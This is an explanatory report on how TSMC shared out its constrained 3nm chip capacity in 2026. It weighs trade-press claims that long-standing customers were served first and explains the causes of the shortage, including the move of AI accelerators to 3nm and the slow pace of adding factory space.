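# How TSMC shared out its scarce 3nm chip capacity in 2026, and whether loyal customers came first

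## How a company obtains 3nm chips from TSMC

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest foundry, a company that makes chips other companies design. It uses its 3-nanometre (3nm) process to make the main processors in recent iPhones and Macs and in many expensive Android phones, as well as a growing number of the chips that train and run AI models. In 2026 customers wanted more 3nm chips than TSMC could make, so it had to divide its output among them. Because its agreements with customers are confidential, outsiders have argued over whether it served its oldest and largest buyers first. To follow that argument, a reader needs to know what a customer buys from a foundry, how long delivery takes, and how far ahead the customer has to ask.

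### Foundries and the 3nm family

Most companies that design advanced chips own no chip factory. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek are fabless companies, which design chips and pay a foundry to make them. Apple, Google and Amazon do the same for chips that go into their own devices and data centres. Intel runs its own factories and competes with TSMC for foundry work, but it also buys 3nm chips from TSMC. Since its founding in 1987, TSMC's policy has been to sell no chips under its own name, so that it never competes with a customer. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC counted 534 customers and 12,682 different products.

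A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, defined by its transistors, its wiring and the long sequence of steps for making them. Chips made on a newer node usually fit more transistors into the same area and use less power for the same work. The "3nm" in the node's name is no longer the size of any part of the chip. The name covers a family of related processes, which TSMC abbreviates as N3.

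| Variant | Volume production | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N3 (often called N3B) | since 2022 | first version, for phones and computing |
| N3E | since 2023 | enhanced version |
| N3P | since 2024 | enhancement of N3E |
| N3X | since 2025 | high-performance computing |
| N3C | expected in 2026 | smaller cells, simpler and cheaper process |
| N3A | qualified for cars in 2025 | automotive version, based on N3E |

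TSMC's first 3nm process, N3B, had yield problems (too few working chips per wafer) and cost too much for the density it gained, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its successor, N3E, needs far fewer layers of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most expensive way of printing a pattern on silicon, and more customers adopted it. By early 2026, N3 variants had gone into Apple's A17 to A19 iPhone processors and M3 to M5 Mac chips, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite series, MediaTek's Dimensity phone chips, and Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors.

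AI accelerators, the chips built to train or run AI models, mostly moved to 3nm later. Google's seventh-generation TPU uses N3E, while Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin use N3P. As late as the fourth quarter of 2025, heise online's *Chip manufacturing* listed Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek as "presumably" the largest 3nm customers. The "presumably" is warranted because TSMC does not break down each node's revenue by customer.

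TSMC publishes its revenue by node. The 3nm family brought in NT$794 billion (New Taiwan dollars) in 2025, about 24% of wafer revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 it brought in NT$321 billion, 71% more than a year earlier and about 30% of wafer revenue. The older 5nm family still brought in slightly more that quarter.

### From design to delivery

A company that wants to sell a new AI accelerator first chooses a node, years before the chip goes on sale. It weighs speed and power use against wafer price, expected yield, and whether TSMC will have capacity.

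The engineers then design the chip to the rules of that node, which TSMC supplies in a process design kit. This is a set of files that their design software uses, covering how narrow a wire may be, how close together two features may sit and how each transistor behaves electrically. Much of a modern chip consists of ready-made blocks, such as memory arrays and high-speed connections, which TSMC and its partners license for reuse. TSMC says its catalogue contains around 93,000 of these blocks across all its processes. Each block is made for a particular process, so a design team may have to wait until the ones it needs exist for a new node.

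The customer hands over the finished design at a stage called tape-out. The foundry turns the design into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and runs a first batch of wafers. A wafer is a 300 mm silicon disc on which many chips are made at once. The customer tests the samples, corrects mistakes (sometimes with new masks and another batch) and then orders volume production. It measures this production in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter the line for its product. Each wafer goes through well over a thousand steps. The foundry or a contractor then cuts it into individual chips, called dies, and tests and packages them.

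C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said on the company's January 2026 results call that designing a product for an advanced technology takes two to three years, and ramping up its production takes another one to two. The times given here for individual steps are industry rules of thumb. Samples come back some months after tape-out, and testing and correction can take most of another year. Once volume production begins, a 3nm wafer spends roughly three to four months in the factory, and packaging and testing add several weeks. A customer that gets more wafer starts in April is therefore unlikely to have finished accelerators before the autumn. These lead times make customers plan early, and TSMC's management said on the third-quarter 2025 results call that customers now engage with it up to three years ahead, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

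A finished design is hard to move to another node because the design rules differ. Engineers must replace the basic circuit cells, license new versions of the ready-made blocks, lay out the chip again, and recheck its timing and power. Analog circuits, which handle continuous signals rather than ones and zeros, are especially hard to move, and TSMC publishes separate design procedures for migrating them. The new design then needs its own masks, samples and tests. Moving within a family can be much easier. TSMC kept N3C's rules compatible with earlier N3 designs so that customers could reuse their blocks with little work. But designs for N3B needed significant rework to run on N3E, even though both nodes are in the N3 family.

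Changing foundries is harder, because Samsung and Intel, the only other companies with comparable processes, use their own transistors, design kits and libraries. A company can hedge by preparing one product for two foundries. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is doing this with its AI5 and AI6 chips at Samsung and TSMC. The company must pay for much of the physical design twice and start long before a shortage is apparent. A customer that learns in the spring that it will not get its 3nm wafers cannot move the same chip to another foundry in time for Christmas.

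### Capacity, utilisation and packaging

Capacity is the number of wafers a factory can process in a given period with the machines it has. The industry usually quotes it per month and per node. Utilisation is the share of that capacity the factory uses. Allocation is the share of the output that one customer receives. In SemiAnalysis's model, for example, smartphone chips account for 437,000 N3 wafer starts in 2026, or about 36,000 a month, and each phone-chip customer's allocation is part of that total.

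Wafers are a better unit than chips because chips differ so much in size. A 300 mm wafer holds roughly 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor. It holds only around 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, a size typical of big accelerators and near the largest that lithography machines can print in one exposure. Defects reduce the number of working dies in both cases, but they ruin a larger share of large dies.

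Company-wide figures are of little use for judging a shortage at one node. TSMC had capacity for more than 17 million wafers in 2025 (counting smaller wafers as fractions of a 300 mm one) and shipped 15.0 million, somewhat under 88% of capacity. Those totals cover 305 process technologies, some of them decades old, and an idle line for old car chips cannot make an iPhone processor. For 3nm, by contrast, Chiam and colleagues expected utilisation to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026. That is possible because nameplate capacity is a planning figure, which TSMC can exceed by running its lines harder and sending wafers to other factories for some of the layers. The 3nm figure is an analyst's estimate, and TSMC does not publish a rate to check it against.

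Most of a factory's costs stay the same whether it is full or half empty, so extra wafers are very profitable. In *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, StatementDog's transcript of the results call for the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC names higher utilisation as one reason its gross margin rose to 62.3%. These fixed costs also make an empty factory very costly, so TSMC wants firm evidence of demand before it builds a new factory.

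Once the wafers are made, large AI accelerators still need advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory in one unit. TSMC's main version is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It places one or more processor dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on an interposer, a thin layer whose dense wiring moves data between them much faster than a circuit board could. TSMC has made CoWoS units with interposers 3.5 times the area of a single lithography exposure since 2024, and it planned to qualify a larger version, at 5.5 times the exposure area, in 2026.

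CoWoS packaging has its own factories, machines and waiting list, so a customer can have enough wafers but too little packaging, or the reverse. Phone processors generally do not use CoWoS, and TSMC packages many of them with a cheaper method called InFO. iPhone chips and Nvidia chips therefore compete for 3nm wafers but not for CoWoS, which matters for any claim that TSMC took capacity from one to serve the other.

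Wafers brought in 86% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and advanced packaging about 8%, according to VectorShift's *2025 q4 summary*, a machine-made digest of the same results call. Packaging had been the tighter constraint on AI chips in earlier years, but by March 2026 Chiam and colleagues judged that the CoWoS shortage was easing and that wafers had become the main bottleneck. They add that TSMC sizes its CoWoS expansion to the N3 wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines need dies to package. Customers can get N3 wafers only from TSMC, but they have other options for packaging. Nvidia has used the contractor Amkor for some of its H200 accelerators, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's rival technique, EMIB, to differing degrees.

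### How customers book capacity

A company starts booking capacity by telling TSMC how many wafers it expects to need, by node and by quarter, and it revises this forecast as its plans change. TSMC adds up its customers' forecasts but doesn't simply accept them, since a customer that fears a shortage has reason to ask for too much. TSMC says that it plans capacity with its customers and with "our customers' customers". For AI chips, these indirect customers are largely the cloud companies that buy accelerators from Nvidia or commission their own. Manufacturing Dive reported from the January 2026 results call that cloud companies were also approaching TSMC directly to ask for capacity.

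A forecast made three years ahead is only loosely binding. A purchase order is more binding, but foundry customers generally order a particular product only a few months ahead, because designs and markets change too quickly to commit earlier. Some customers cover the gap with a capacity agreement, which can run for several years and requires payment up front.

These prepayments are the only part of the system that appears in public accounts. TSMC records them as "temporary receipts", which it defines as payments from customers "to retain the Company's capacity". Once a customer has met the terms, it agrees with TSMC whether the money will be refunded or deducted from the customer's bills. The balances below, in billions of New Taiwan dollars, come from TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* and *2026Q2 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026).

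| Date | Current | Noncurrent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2024 | 198.6 | 92.5 | 291.1 |
| 30 June 2025 | 156.0 | 65.9 | 221.9 |
| 31 December 2025 | 146.6 | 43.3 | 189.9 |
| 30 June 2026 | 141.9 | 92.4 | 234.2 |

The total fell by about a third during 2025, although demand for AI chips was strong. It can fall even when demand is strong because it shrinks whenever TSMC settles an old agreement. In the first half of 2026 it rose by 23%. The whole increase was classified as noncurrent, which normally means that TSMC does not expect to settle it within a year. Customers were most likely paying to secure capacity further ahead. But the figures cover every node and TSMC does not say who paid, so they cannot show that a 3nm customer paid to secure capacity.

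Other public documents do not fill the gap either. TSMC states that it has no material contracts outside the ordinary course of business. Its supply agreements with customers are part of that ordinary business, so it does not publish them. It must disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of revenue, and for 2025 it listed two, "Customer A" at 19% and "Customer B" at 17%. Most analysts take them to be Nvidia and Apple. In their own filings, Nvidia and AMD report purchase commitments as totals across many suppliers and do not list TSMC's 3nm wafers separately.

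The size of TSMC's 3nm business is public, as is the total that customers have paid to reserve capacity of all kinds. The number of 3nm wafers each customer has reserved, the price, the penalty for taking fewer, and any promise of priority in a shortage are secret. When a news story or an analyst gives a figure for one company's 3nm allocation, the figure comes from a model or from someone who spoke without permission, unless the company itself disclosed it.

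## What DigiTimes reported in March 2026 and what the report rests on

The claim that TSMC served its long-standing customers first comes from unnamed sources in the trade press. It spread from *TSMC prioritises AI, core clients; 3nm capacity remains constrained*, published by the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes on 27 March 2026. Only the headline and one sentence are readable without a subscription. According to that sentence, AI demand from cloud companies was tightening the supply of advanced chips, and TSMC's 3nm capacity was the most constrained part of it at the end of the first quarter. DigiTimes attributes this to "IC design houses", companies that design chips but don't manufacture them. The free text doesn't identify them or give their number.

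Two free English-language articles retold more of the story. Wccftech's *TSMC's 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* (2026), by the hardware reporter Muhammad Zuhair, appeared the same day. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, summarised an account from the Chinese site TechWeb, so its version had passed through another newsroom and at least one translation.

| Claim | DigiTimes, free text | Wccftech | TechNode |
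| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3nm is very short | yes, and the tightest node | yes, credited to DigiTimes | yes, credited to DigiTimes |
| Some customers come first | "AI, core clients" (headline) | "long-term, loyal" customers | no |
| Companies have to change product plans | no | yes, credited to DigiTimes | yes |
| Lack of capacity costs chip designers business | no | yes, in a quotation from DigiTimes | yes |
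| Procurement is the biggest operating problem | no | yes, in the same quotation | yes, ahead of technology |
| Buyers have to try other foundries | no | yes, credited to DigiTimes | no |
| Apple and Nvidia benefit | no | "likely", with no source | no |

### The claims one by one

The shortage itself is well supported. Chiam and colleagues had described it two weeks earlier. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm, wrote on 30 April that AI chips were crowding onto 3nm before most high-end phone and PC processors had moved off it. In *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, an analysis for the research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) also described advanced nodes as in short supply but did not single out 3nm.

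The order of priority is the more important claim, and its wording changed between DigiTimes and Wccftech. In DigiTimes's headline, TSMC "prioritises AI, core clients". The comma probably means "and", as it usually does in headlines, so AI customers and core customers would be two groups. Zuhair's Wccftech headline leaves out AI and gives priority only to "long-term, loyal" customers. In the body of the article, Zuhair writes that only those customers receive their products at all. That can't be literally true, and Zuhair later says Intel and AMD get some capacity, though far less than AI companies.

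Leaving out AI turned a claim about both AI and loyalty into one about loyalty alone. The difference matters for core customers that don't focus on AI and for AI companies that aren't core customers. MediaTek has bought from TSMC for many years, mostly for phones and other consumer devices, while a start-up with a new AI accelerator has no such history. MediaTek should do well in a shortage if core customers come first, and the start-up should if AI comes first. Nvidia is both an old customer and the leading seller of AI chips, so generous supply to Nvidia fits either rule.

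Both retellings describe companies reworking their product plans, but neither names one. DigiTimes was more specific in July, when Liu (2026) reported in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* that phone-chip makers were moving their flagship products to 2nm that year, largely to escape the crowded 3nm node.

The two versions differ slightly on how companies lose business. Zuhair quotes DigiTimes as saying that "insufficient capacity makes it difficult to win business", so the customer goes elsewhere. In TechNode's summary, companies without 3nm capacity are themselves reluctant to accept orders from their customers. Either could happen to a firm that designs custom AI chips for cloud companies, because it has to promise finished chips by a certain date and can't do that without wafers.

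TechNode also reported that the fight for capacity had overtaken technology as chipmakers' most pressing problem. The quotation in Wccftech is milder, describing procurement and allocation as the biggest operational challenges "at present" without comparing them to technology. Later reporting fits the milder version better. In August, DigiTimes's *雲端AI晶片不只技術還要有搶產能本事 包產能、簽長約再現* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the competition for capacity, cited design houses as saying that customers now choose a supplier by whether it can reliably get enough capacity, as well as by technology and cost.

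The two retellings may not be independent. TechNode credits DigiTimes with a list of companies competing for TSMC's capacity, from designers of GPUs and CPUs to the big cloud companies. Zuhair's article has a very similar list near the start, but as part of his own introduction. TechWeb may have worked from Wccftech's article and mistaken its opening for DigiTimes's reporting. If so, the agreement between the two versions adds little evidence of what DigiTimes reported.

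### Apple and Nvidia

The public evidence doesn't support the popular claim that DigiTimes reported Apple and Nvidia being served first. The free text of the March DigiTimes article names no customer. Zuhair credits DigiTimes for the reports of the shortage, the disrupted plans and the priority for loyal customers, but gives no source for calling Apple and Nvidia "likely among the biggest beneficiaries". Zuhair would have had little reason to write "likely" if DigiTimes had named them. TechNode names only Amazon and Microsoft, as companies trying to get capacity. The paid text of the DigiTimes article could still name Apple and Nvidia, but based on what is public, the claim about them is Zuhair's inference.

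Zuhair also writes that the two companies have "exclusive access to production lines". This is wrong for 3nm as a whole, since Intel, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Google and Amazon all have chips on the node. TSMC may set aside particular lines for particular customers, but Zuhair cites no source for this. Bits&Chips' *TSMC's capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung* cites a report in The Information that TSMC told Nvidia and Broadcom it couldn't give them as much capacity as they wanted.

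DigiTimes did name Nvidia and Apple in other articles that year. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cited supply chain sources who said the two companies continued to dominate TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging. The same article reported that Annapurna, Amazon's chip design subsidiary, was getting more 3nm capacity, so the two leaders had not shut everyone else out. Dominance also depends on order size, since two companies that place the largest orders will take most of the output even if TSMC gives every customer the same fraction of what it asks for.

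DigiTimes's other reporting on Apple fits less well with the idea that TSMC put loyal customers first. In January, Wang's *Nvidia challenges Apple's longtime TSMC priority* described Apple as losing the preferential access it had held for more than a decade, because AI demand was shifting power to Nvidia and other buyers of high-performance computing (HPC) chips. In May, Liu's *TSMC's 3nm crunch will keep Apple Mac supply constrained* reported that the 3nm shortage was limiting the supply of Macs, so any protection Apple had in March was incomplete.

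### Why the design houses deserve a hearing

The design houses were well placed to know about refusals, because TSMC responds directly to their forecasts and no outside analyst sees those exchanges. Some Taiwanese firms design chips for several other companies and order the wafers for them, so they can compare how TSMC treats large and small clients. When such a firm loses a contract, it may also learn which rival had the wafers. DigiTimes doesn't say in its free text whether any of its sources were firms of this kind.

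Their account also matches an earlier one. On 9 January, TechNode's *TSMC slows launch of new 3nm projects, encourages clients to consider 2nm* (2026) cited unnamed chipmakers who said TSMC had paused the launch of new 3nm projects and raised its prices. AI chips and flagship phone processors had filled the existing capacity. Industry analysts added that TSMC was steering customers in early planning towards 2nm. After such a freeze, one would expect design houses to complain, as they did in March, that they couldn't get 3nm wafers.

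A foundry also has commercial reasons to look after returning customers. A customer that buys on every node helps keep the foundry's factories full in slumps as well as booms, while one that comes only when its usual supplier is full may leave when the shortage ends. Returning customers also make planning easier, because TSMC can check their forecasts against ten years of orders, a record it lacks for newcomers. On this view, TSMC could favour old customers simply because their forecasts are safer to build for.

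Some evidence suggests that TSMC has worked this way before. An older SemiAnalysis article, which uses figures from 2021, described AMD and MediaTek as "preferred" customers. Both bought most of their leading-edge chips from TSMC alone. In return, according to the article, they got most of the leading-edge wafers they needed and hardly had to prepay for capacity. The article also mentions that Apple's unusually close integration with TSMC had hidden the early problems of new nodes from other customers. A buyer willing to go first on an immature process is valuable to a foundry, so TSMC probably took that into account when capacity ran short.

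This makes it plausible that long-term customers had an advantage in 2026. But AMD doesn't fit Wccftech's account well. SemiAnalysis counted it among the preferred customers, while Zuhair lists it among the companies whose allocation is far below that of the AI sector. AMD's standing may have changed, a long relationship may have secured less than it once did, or Zuhair, who cites no figures, may be mistaken.

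### What a refused customer can't see

A customer that TSMC turns down knows its own allocation but not the rule that produced it. Suppose a small design house asked in early 2026 for wafers for a new chip, and TSMC refused. TSMC might have been protecting old customers. It might also have closed the node to all new projects, as the chipmakers told TechNode in January, or filled it with orders that other companies had planned two years before. In each case, the design house would get the same answer, and old customers would do better because they have existing 3nm projects and early bookings.

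Better evidence would compare the share of requested capacity that each customer received, ideally among customers that asked at the same time, but TSMC keeps those figures secret. At TSMC's Q1 2026 earnings call on 16 April, its chairman denied having favourites.

Newcomers' access to 3nm also weakens a strict version of the loyalty claim. *TSMC updates* (2026), DigiTimes's running list of TSMC stories, includes Arm's announcement on 24 March of a data-centre processor built on the scarce 3nm node, three days before the report about core clients. Arm was known for licensing processor designs to other companies. This was its first mass-produced chip, so it had no record of large wafer orders for its own products. The announcement doesn't show how many wafers Arm received, and its long partnership with TSMC may have helped.

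The design houses also had an interest in how the story came out. A company that ordered too few wafers in 2024 would probably rather tell its clients that TSMC put bigger customers first than admit an expensive mistake. Talk of a severe shortage also helps it justify higher prices. These motives are a reason to doubt the design houses' explanation more than the refusals themselves, which clients would eventually notice anyway.

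Some companies may have received fewer wafers because they wanted fewer. In April, Chen's *MediaTek, Qualcomm reportedly cut smartphone AP orders with TSMC* reported that the two companies had reduced their orders for phone processors while expensive memory was leading manufacturers to lower their sales targets. Someone who saw only the smaller number of wafers could easily think TSMC had refused to supply more.

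### Broadcom's statement that week

One TSMC customer, the chip designer Broadcom, spoke about the shortage on the record. In *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck* (Reuters, 24 March), Lee reported that Natarajan Ramachandran, a director of product marketing at Broadcom, had told reporters that TSMC was reaching its production limits. Ramachandran said he would have called TSMC's capacity "infinite" until a few years earlier. He said TSMC would be adding capacity into 2027, but that in 2026 the bottleneck had "choked the supply chain".

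Ramachandran's remarks are stronger evidence of the shortage than DigiTimes's report, because he is a named employee of a large TSMC customer and spoke in public. They are weaker evidence about 3nm, since he works in the division that makes chips for network connections and, in the remarks Reuters quotes, speaks of TSMC's capacity in general. He says nothing about which customers TSMC serves first.

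He did say that many customers were signing agreements with suppliers that committed capacity for up to three or four years. It isn't clear that he meant TSMC, since he had also been discussing lasers and circuit boards. But if 3nm customers were making similar commitments, that could explain much of what the design houses saw. Large, established companies can most easily promise to buy for four years, and a smaller firm that asked later would find the capacity gone. Even so, The Information reported that TSMC told two companies it could not fully supply them, and one was Broadcom, a TSMC customer for many years.

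## Why 3nm capacity ran short

The design houses, Broadcom and TSMC all described the same shortage, though they disagreed about who got the chips. Capacity ran short mainly because almost every large designer of AI chips moved to 3nm at about the same time, and TSMC, which had built the node mostly for phones and PCs, needed years to add factory space.

TSMC must have seen the move coming, because customers choose a node years before they need wafers in volume, but it underestimated the quantity. In the transcript of TSMC's January results call, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei forecast that revenue would grow by close to 30% in 2026, in US dollars. TSMC raised the forecast to above 30% in April and to slightly above 40% in July. *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese account of the October call, gives the next forecast as about 44%. Higher prices may explain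 part of the increase, but in January TSMC still expected much less growth than it got.

### AI chips move to 3nm together

Until 2026, most 3nm wafers went into chips for phones and PCs. The main families of AI accelerators then moved to 3nm too, according to Chiam and colleagues.

| Company | Chips on 3nm | Timing and details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Rubin | follows Blackwell, which uses a process in the 5nm family |
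| Google | TPU v7 and v8 | v7 in production since 2025, v8 starting in 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | first wafers in early 2026, most output in the second half |
| AMD | MI350X and parts of MI400 | MI400's compute dies use 2nm |
| Meta | MTIA | much smaller volumes |

Each accelerator also needs other chips, and many of those moved to 3nm too. Nvidia's Vera server processor, which feeds data to Rubin, consists entirely of 3nm dies. So do the switches that connect accelerators, including Nvidia's NVLink 6 and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. Rubin's faster network links need 3nm signal processors at the ends of their optical cables. On the April call, TSMC also listed HBM base dies, the bottom layer in a stack of high-bandwidth memory, among its 3nm products.

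Demand for server processors grew further as companies began to use AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running other software, mostly on ordinary processors. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that processors and accelerators use the same kind of leading-edge technology, and that TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of each. A cloud company that wants more server processors for its agents may therefore be competing with its own orders for accelerators.

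Chiam and colleagues estimate, from SemiAnalysis's model, that AI will use just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include server processors and network chips for AI as well as accelerators. Phones and PCs use most of the rest.

If 3nm output grew by 25% in 2027, AI would take about 80% more wafers than in 2026, and all other customers together would get less than half as many. The 25% is an illustration. An analyst on the July call quoted it as TSMC's own figure for yearly growth in 3nm and 5nm capacity combined, and Wei replied that the number was now bigger. Part of the fall for other customers comes from flagship phone chips moving to 2nm, a move that Chiam and colleagues attribute to existing plans as well as to the shortage.

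TSMC's revenue has shifted in the same direction. The third-quarter figures below come from Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October results, and the others come from TSMC's calls. The node columns show shares of wafer revenue, and the last two show shares of total revenue.

| Quarter | Revenue (US$ billion) | 2nm | 3nm | 5nm | HPC | Smartphones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
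| Q4 2025 | 33.7 | – | 28% | 35% | 55% | 32% |
| Q1 2026 | 35.9 | – | 25% | 36% | 61% | 26% |
| Q2 2026 | 40.2 | 3% | 30% | 33% | 66% | 22% |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 8% | 33% | 28% | 68% | 21% |

Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's high-performance computing (HPC) revenue rose by about 70% and its smartphone revenue fell by about 9%. These totals can't confirm SemiAnalysis's 60% figure, because they cover every node and count Macs and other PCs as HPC.

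Revenue from 3nm slipped in the first quarter of 2026, even though DigiTimes reported at the time that 3nm was the node in shortest supply. The delay between starting a wafer and selling it probably explains much of this, since many of the wafers that customers were competing for in March were still in the factory. TSMC's inventory rose by six days of sales that quarter, which the company attributed partly to strong 3nm demand.

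### How many accelerators a wafer makes

Phones are the obvious place to look for more AI wafers. How much they could supply depends on how many accelerators fit on a wafer. The die counts given earlier come from a common approximation:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a phone-sized die of 100 mm², the result is 707 − 67, or 640 dies. For an accelerator die of 800 mm², it is 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65. The accelerator die is eight times the size, but a wafer holds only about a tenth as many because more of the area at the edge is wasted.

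Defects widen the gap. In a simple model, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−SD), where S is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. TSMC doesn't publish D for 3nm. With an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of the small dies would have no defects but only 45% of the large ones, leaving about 580 phone chips or 29 accelerator dies per wafer. Designers can also sell some damaged accelerator dies after switching off the faulty parts.

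Chiam and colleagues estimate how many more accelerators TSMC could make if it used some of the 437,000 3nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026. With 25% of those wafers, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. With 5%, it could make about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs or 0.3 million more TPU v7s. The estimate is meant for a case where phone makers cut orders as sales weaken, rather than one where TSMC takes wafers away from them.

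A quarter of 437,000 wafers is 109,250, so the estimate works out to about 6 Rubin GPUs or 14 TPUs per wafer. Both figures are low if only the compute dies are counted. A Rubin GPU contains two compute dies, each close to the 800 mm² in the example, so a wafer without defects would hold enough dies for 32 GPUs. Even if only 45% of the dies worked, there would be enough for 14 GPUs.

Defects alone could explain the difference for the TPU. Like Rubin, TPU v7 has two compute dies, and if they were about as large as Rubin's, a 45% yield would give roughly the 14 TPUs per wafer that SemiAnalysis estimates. But the same yield would give more than twice as many Rubin GPUs per wafer as SemiAnalysis estimates. Nvidia and Google use closely related 3nm processes, so it would be surprising if their yields differed that much.

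The most likely explanation is that SemiAnalysis also counts the companion chips. Nvidia supplies one Vera processor for every two Rubin GPUs and connects the GPUs through 3nm switches. Google links TPUs largely to one another, so a TPU system needs fewer switch chips. But companion chips would have to use a lot of silicon to account for the gap. At a 45% yield, 6 GPUs need 12 of the wafer's 29 good dies. The silicon from the other 17 would have to go to companion chips, which is nearly three large dies' worth for each GPU. SemiAnalysis may also be assuming lower yields. The free part of the article doesn't give the die sizes, yields or companion chips behind the estimate, so nobody can fully reproduce it from that part alone.

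The estimate is mainly useful as a guide to scale. Even the 25% scenario, which Chiam and colleagues call extreme, would free only about 9,000 wafers a month. Phone makers would lose a quarter of their 3nm supply, and AI companies would gain the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the monthly capacity the trade press reported for the second quarter.

### Why TSMC couldn't quickly make more

Chiam and colleagues identify cleanroom space as the main physical limit. A cleanroom is the part of a factory where the air is filtered well enough to make chips, and TSMC had no spare room for more 3nm machines. A new factory takes two to three years to build, according to Wei, and another one to two to reach full output.

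TSMC began adding 3nm fabs in 2026, but none of them could relieve that year's shortage. The building for its second Arizona fab, which will make 3nm chips, was already complete in January, but TSMC planned to install the machines during 2026 and start volume production in the second half of 2027. Wei said that month that capital spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029.

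TSMC's usual planning also left it short of space for 3nm. Wei explained in April that the company historically did not add capacity to a node once the node had reached its target. It reserved its land in Taiwan for the newest node, which has to be close to the company's researchers while they work out its early problems. In 2026 that node was 2nm, which TSMC was expanding in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) indicates the scale of that expansion.

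This policy made sense while customers moved quickly to newer nodes. Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, said on the January call that a node's revenue used to peak in its second or third year of mass production, whereas newer nodes could earn more in their fourth or fifth. Under the old pattern, phone makers would have been moving from 3nm to 2nm by 2026, freeing capacity for the next customers. Instead, AI companies arrived before enough phone and PC chips had moved off 3nm. Wei described later groups of customers as a second and third wave that kept demand high.

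Until new fabs open, TSMC can make more 3nm wafers mainly by running its lines more efficiently and using capacity from older nodes. It is converting 5nm machines in Tainan to 3nm and sharing some work among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. Many machines can serve more than one node, but a 3nm wafer generally needs more processing than a 5nm one, so the same machines would make fewer wafers a month at 3nm unless TSMC added equipment.

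A bigger obstacle is that customers still want 5nm. Nvidia's Blackwell uses that family, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to outsell Rubin throughout 2026. If TSMC converted too many 5nm machines, it would lose Blackwells in order to make Rubins. The revenue figures fit a cautious approach. The 5nm family's share fell from 36% in the first quarter to 28% in the third, but TSMC's total revenue grew so much that 5nm revenue stayed roughly flat. Over the same period, 3nm revenue rose by about 70%. (Both calculations assume that wafers made up a steady share of TSMC's revenue.)

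### Monthly capacity through 2026

TSMC doesn't publish its 3nm capacity. In June, TechNode cited supply chain sources who said it had reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter and still fell short of orders. Most of that capacity was at Fab 18 in southern Taiwan. *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) gives the same range but credits Taiwan's Commercial Times, while TechNode credits a Chinese site, Icsmart. The figures are identical and were published a day apart, so both articles probably draw on one report.

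TSMC's accounts support the range. At that rate the company could make 480,000 to 525,000 wafers in a quarter. Its second-quarter 3nm revenue was NT$321 billion, or about US$19,000 to US$21,000 for each of those wafers, close to the trade press's usual figure of about US$20,000. This is only a rough check, because TSMC started many of the wafers it sold that quarter in the previous quarter, when capacity may have been lower.

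The range fits less well with SemiAnalysis's model. At 36,000 wafers a month, phones would use 21% to 23% of capacity. If AI used just under 60%, nearly a fifth, or about 30,000 wafers a month, would be left for PCs and everything else. That would be enough to make about 150 million PC processors a year, at 150 mm² each and before defects, which seems too many for Apple's Macs and Intel's 3nm models. SemiAnalysis may have assumed a lower total, perhaps because capacity was smaller at the start of the year.

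The June range is the latest monthly figure for 3nm, but output probably rose afterwards. TSMC's 3nm revenue was about 28% higher in the third quarter than in the second. TechNode reported that TSMC planned to raise 3nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. Even if every customer paid the full increase from July, TSMC would have sold about 11% more wafers, assuming a similar mix of products.

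This did not end the shortage. In September, Chen reported that 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS were all still in short supply. Yicai quoted Wei in October as saying the gap between supply and demand was still large. He said he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

Nobody outside TSMC knows how far demand exceeds supply. On the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts were assuming that demand for 3nm and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked if the true figure was much larger. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". Customers' requests may overstate the gap. Earlier in the call, Wei said that each customer tells the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If Nvidia, Google and Amazon each plan to win the same AI business, their combined forecasts will exceed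 what the market can use.

### Memory, power and packaging

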